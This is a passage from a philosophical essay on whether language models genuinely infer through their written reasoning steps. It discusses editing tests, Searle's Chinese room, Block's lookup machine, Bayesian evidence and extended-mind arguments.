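The five cups allow a harder test, in which familiar phrases are less likely to help. In the earlier example, the third instruction was to reverse the last three cups, and the final order was E A B D C. An experimenter could tell the model that the third instruction is uncertain and might have been to swap the first two cups, which would make the final order B D E A C. A reasoner who kept track of what supported each line should now give both orders as possible. If the instruction could have been anything, all 120 orders are possible and the reasoner should decline to choose. A model might fail this test only because its training rewarded it for always giving an answer, so the experimenter should first check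 that it can decline when the question contains no information about the order.

Some evidence suggests that models do not keep their conclusions in line with their premises. In *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, Natarajan applies three conditions for rule-following that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot drew from Wittgenstein. A rule-follower must act in a social environment, have a history of training by example, reward or punishment, and treat some of its responses as correct and others as incorrect. Natarajan grants that language models meet the first two conditions but argues that they only seem to meet the third.

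In the argument's thought experiment, Galileo edits the weights of a model trained on medieval texts. The model now says the sun is the center of the universe, but it still says the sun goes around the earth. Experiments support this part of the story. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing a model's stored belief often failed to change the beliefs that depended on it.

This is a serious problem for the idea that everything in a model's weights forms a system of reasons, but less of a problem for written chains, because their premises are in the text. When Greenblatt put tables of facts in a prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 followed links between them that it usually could not follow from memory. Natarajan also assumes, without testing this on a real model, that the medieval model would ignore evidence that Galileo put in its prompt.

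Hlobil's puzzle suggests another experiment. After a model draws a conclusion, the experimenter could ask it in a separate conversation whether that step is a good one, then show it that judgment and ask it to solve the problem again. If it keeps making steps it has just called bad, its judgments don't affect its conclusions. If it stops making them, even for mistakes it has never seen corrected, its judgments about support do affect its conclusions.

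A model that passed all these tests would satisfy Melis's behavioral conditions for unreflective taking, and probably the implicit taking that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. It might not satisfy Valaris, who requires something we can assess as rational or irrational, as we do beliefs. No result could settle the matter on Boghossian's original view, because he treats rule-following as something we cannot analyze into anything an experiment could detect.

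## Would a calculator pass the test, and would a quick human inference fail it?

If needing written steps were the test for inference, a pocket calculator would count as inferring, because it also depends on results it has stored. Someone who sees a wet street and immediately concludes that it rained would not, because she doesn't need a long series of steps. Most people would reject both conclusions, so needing written steps seems neither sufficient nor necessary for inference.

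### A machine that needs its stored results

Someone adding a column of figures on an abacus will get the wrong total if the beads slip halfway through. A Turing machine depends in the same way on the marks on its tape. A defender of machine inference can't easily dismiss the Turing machine example, because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that written steps let a transformer solve every problem in P, and their proof works by making the transformer imitate a Turing machine.

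A very simple program can do the repeated squaring described earlier with one slot of memory, which it overwrites with each new remainder. If the starting number is 5 and the fixed number is 77, the slot holds 5, 25, 9, 4 and 16 in turn. A model might write the same numbers in sentences, such as "Squaring 25 gives 625, which leaves 9." Even if the model passes the editing tests described earlier, the program passes them too.

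| What an experimenter does | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Erases the 9 before the next squaring | Gets the final number wrong |
| Changes the 9 to 10 | Stores 23 next, which is correct for 10 |
| Starts from a number nobody has tried | Still gets the right remainders |
| Replaces 77 with a 2,048-bit number | Still works, and has no known way to skip the intermediate remainders |

Requiring a rule of logic instead of arithmetic would not help much, because a program of a few lines can take any two sentences of the form "P" and "if P, then Q" and write "Q". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could still exclude it, but only because their account concerns mental states and the program presumably has none.

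A defender could accept that these programs infer. Calculating is ordinarily a kind of thinking, and a calculator calculates, so perhaps it thinks a little. But if a five-dollar calculator infers, it is unsurprising that a language model does too. The usefulness of a calculator's answers doesn't show whether it infers. Restall points out in *What do calculators tell us about meaning?* that a person can learn from a calculator that 245 × 46 = 11,270, although the calculator has no beliefs or knowledge.

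### What a model has that the program lacks

The most obvious difference is breadth. The program does one thing, while a model can also give the date of Euler's death or keep track of five cups. Breadth alone can't be what matters, because a collection of a thousand single-purpose programs would be no better at inferring than any one of them, and a person who could reason only about chess would still be reasoning. Breadth could matter if the same general procedures work in many subjects. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, suggests that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits he can't say much more about it.

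A model's steps also have content drawn from language. The number in the program's slot stands for a remainder only because someone uses the program that way, and it could just as well stand for a price. A model learned the word "Euler" from text about Euler, so the word already had a meaning that neither the model nor its user assigned. This difference could matter a great deal, because a state that isn't about anything can't be a premise. But it matters only if the model uses words in line with their public meaning, and some models in the maze experiments did not.

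The program and the model also differ in how their method is chosen. *What is it to think* describes arithmetic as a paradigm of algorithmic thinking, in which rules determine both whether a step is allowed and which rule to apply next. This makes calculating machines relatively easy to build. Asked for the number after a million squarings, the program squares a million times. A model that has written 25, 9, 4, 16 and 25 again might notice that the sequence repeats every four squarings and immediately answer 16. A reasoner who chooses between methods can choose well or badly without malfunctioning, and several philosophers connect inference with being open to criticism for such choices. But a programmer could add a check for repeated numbers that lets the program take the same shortcut, so the difference is in how many such choices a system can make that nobody planned for.

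Finally, a model can use its results for other purposes. The program can only square the 9 in its slot, but a model that has written 9 could use it to find a mistake, explain the method to a child, or answer whether any remainder was a multiple of three. This seems the most important of the four differences, because believing something includes being ready to use it wherever it is relevant. If someone could use "it rained" to conclude that the streets are wet, but never to decide whether to water the garden, we would doubt that they believed it had rained. An experimenter could test a model by letting it finish a chain and then asking unexpected questions about the intermediate results.

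None of these differences depends on needing written steps. A model that answered everything in a single pass could have all four.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives a reason to think that none of them matters. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of them.

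The man in Searle's Chinese room could be following the rules of a language model. If the model used a trillion weights for every token, and he did one multiplication per second, each token would take him more than 30,000 years. He would write down each new symbol and have to read it back before he could continue. The symbols might state a choice of method or answer an unexpected question, but they would still mean nothing to him. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a programmed computer, like an adding machine, understands nothing. If Searle is right, the written steps are not premises for the machine, even if it can't reach the answer without them.

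One common objection is that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle replies that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be only a part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This reply is not conclusive, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. Searle adds that the Chinese-processing part would know only that one squiggle follows another, but his opponents deny that. The room shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing in the room understands.

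Searle also considers giving the program a camera and motors, and argues that these would only supply the man with more symbols. He thinks materials other than living brains might have the causal powers needed for thinking, and considers that an empirical question. Kempt and Lavie can accept much of this, since they hold that simulating human reasoning can be a valid form of reasoning even without complete understanding. The room also raises the question of whether the reasoner would be the network, the character it writes as, or the text itself.

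### An inference that takes one step

Boghossian (2018) distinguishes an argument, a set of statements, from an inference, a movement of thought. In his example about rain, the argument has two premises, but in the matching inference a person goes directly from believing that it rained to believing that the streets are wet. Someone who sees a wet street and concludes that it rained moves just as quickly in the other direction. Her conclusion is riskier, because a street-cleaning truck could have wet the street. If she hears that a truck has just passed, she will probably give up the conclusion, so it seems to rest on what she saw.

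She needs no paper, and her brain has time for only a limited number of steps in sequence. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a thought that takes half a second can involve only about a hundred firings in sequence. A large model has roughly that many layers, although a neuron firing and a layer are very different operations.

If a person's quick conclusion that it rained counts as an inference, then inference does not have to be an inherently serial process, and conclusions that a model reaches in one pass may count too. If a model solves a school word problem without writing any steps, the lack of steps is no reason to deny that it inferred the answer. A model might also read that a street is wet while the parked cars are dry, and immediately write that a cleaning truck must have passed. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out how it reached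 that conclusion, but people can't observe all the steps of their own quick inferences either.

### Need as evidence

A defender of the test can accept both kinds of counterexample by treating a model's need for the written steps as evidence of inference, not as the definition of it. Similarly, footprints are good evidence that someone has walked along a beach, even though a machine could stamp them into the sand and people leave none on rock.

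How strong the evidence is depends on the alternative. Let $N$ be the finding that a model solves a problem only when it writes steps, $I$ the hypothesis that it infers its answer through them, and $R$ a rival hypothesis. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(I \mid N)}{P(R \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid I)}{P(N \mid R)} \times \frac{P(I)}{P(R)}.$$

Suppose $R$ is that the model already has the answer and adds the steps for show. The model should then usually succeed without them. If $N$ has a probability of, say, 80 percent under $I$ and 5 percent under $R$, the finding multiplies the odds of inference over this rival by 16.

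Now suppose that $R$ is the hypothesis that the model merely calculates, as the squaring program does. Such a model would need its intermediate results just as much as a model that infers, so $N$ is equally likely under both hypotheses and doesn't change the odds. The model's need for its written steps is therefore strong evidence that they weren't made up to fit an answer, but it isn't evidence against mere calculation. To tell inference from calculation, an experimenter needs other tests, such as withdrawing a premise or asking the model to use a result for something new.

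### A machine that looks up every answer

Lookup is another alternative to inference. Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin that way, picks one at random and types its next line. Each time the person responds, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. The machine could talk sensibly about anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behavior, rather than its internal process, shows this.

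The machine could never exist in practice. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, each chosen from about $10^{15}$ meaningful ones, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. For a claim about real models, though, size matters. A table of answers for every list of 50 rearrangements of five objects would need

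$$120^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{103}$$

entries. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

Storing the answers to even short lists would fill a model's memory. A trillion 16-bit weights hold $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. At seven bits per answer, that is enough to store the answers to every list of five rearrangements but not every list of six. Millière and Buckner similarly point out that language models in general memorize some of their training text but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they also produce text that was not in it.

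A model that reliably gives the right order after 50 new rearrangements can't be looking up the answers, because the table would be impossibly large. It can't rely on near matches either, because changing any one rearrangement in a list always changes the final order. But a table for adding 50 three-digit numbers would also be impossibly large, and that task is easy to do in parallel, so the number of possible questions rules out lookup whether or not the work is serial.

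Serial problems also limit which methods other than lookup a model can use. As a circuit, a lookup table is very shallow but extremely wide, since it needs a gate for every row. The theorems about transformers assume polynomial size, which excludes such tables. If the usual conjectures are true, a single pass can't replace long serial work with any other shallow method of polynomial size, so a model of fixed depth that solves such problems at every length must carry intermediate results from one pass to the next.

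A model could still look up each step. A table of single moves for five objects has only 14,400 rows, and the model could apply it 50 times. But people do something similar when they multiply large numbers using products they memorized as children. Someone who recalls 7 × 9 is still working out the longer multiplication, because she has to decide which products she needs, put them in the right places and combine them. Organizing the steps in this way answers the objection about lookup, but it doesn't separate a model from a calculator, because the squaring program organizes its steps too.

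### Reasoning on paper

Suppose a person can multiply 4,827 by 6,359 only on paper. She writes 43,443, 241,350, 1,448,100 and 28,962,000, one product for each digit of the second number, and adds them to get 30,694,893. She would fail without the paper, but we would still say that she worked out the answer herself. So a person can reason while keeping intermediate results outside her head.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further and argue that things outside the head can be part of the mind. In the video game Tetris, one of their examples, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in the head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if turning the shape in the head is part of thinking, so is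 turning it on the screen.

Clark and Chalmers also describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address and walks there. They hold that he believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as other people have beliefs stored in memory. If the notebook gave the wrong street, he would walk to the wrong street. Researchers look for the same kind of dependence when they edit a model's written steps.

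*Writing as thinking* (Menary, 2007) applies a similar idea to writing. On this view, writing and rearranging sentences is part of a person's thinking, along with what the brain and body do, and it lets people complete tasks they otherwise could not. The physical form of the writing can also affect how well people reason. In a 2007 experiment, David Landy and Robert Goldstone caused people who knew college-level algebra to make mistakes by changing the spacing in equations. So a model's sensitivity to the form of its text doesn't by itself show that it isn't reasoning.

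Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that something can be closely connected to a thinker without being part of the thinking. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerves that control a muscle are also coupled to it without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa propose that a process is cognitive only if it involves content that doesn't derive from social convention. Written numerals fail this condition because they get their meaning only from convention. *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) replies that Adams and Aizawa have no account of what makes something a cognitive representation or how it gets its content. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

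A person who multiplies on paper works out the answer, whether the paper is part of her mind or only a tool. A critic therefore can't dismiss a model's inference merely because the model stores its intermediate results as text and reads them back.

But the human example doesn't show that the model is a thinker. Otto and the person multiplying on paper already have beliefs and can reason about many things without writing. Clark and Chalmers ask how far such people's minds extend, whereas the debate about models is partly about whether they have minds at all. If the network has no thoughts, connecting it to a page of text will not give it any. Millière and Buckner also note that when people work through a proof on paper, each written line is a key part of the input to the next, while a reasoning model's trace does not always play that role.

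A model's vectors may meet Adams and Aizawa's condition while its written steps fail it. Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states don't get their content by agreement, partly because nobody can pick out a particular brain state in advance and assign it a meaning. Developers don't assign meanings to a model's vectors either, so the vectors could meet the condition if training gives them content of their own. Adams and Aizawa also argued that computers and other consumer electronics couldn't process language, recognize faces in varied conditions or drive cars as people can. Computers can now do all three, so these examples are no longer good evidence that only brains process information in a cognitive way.
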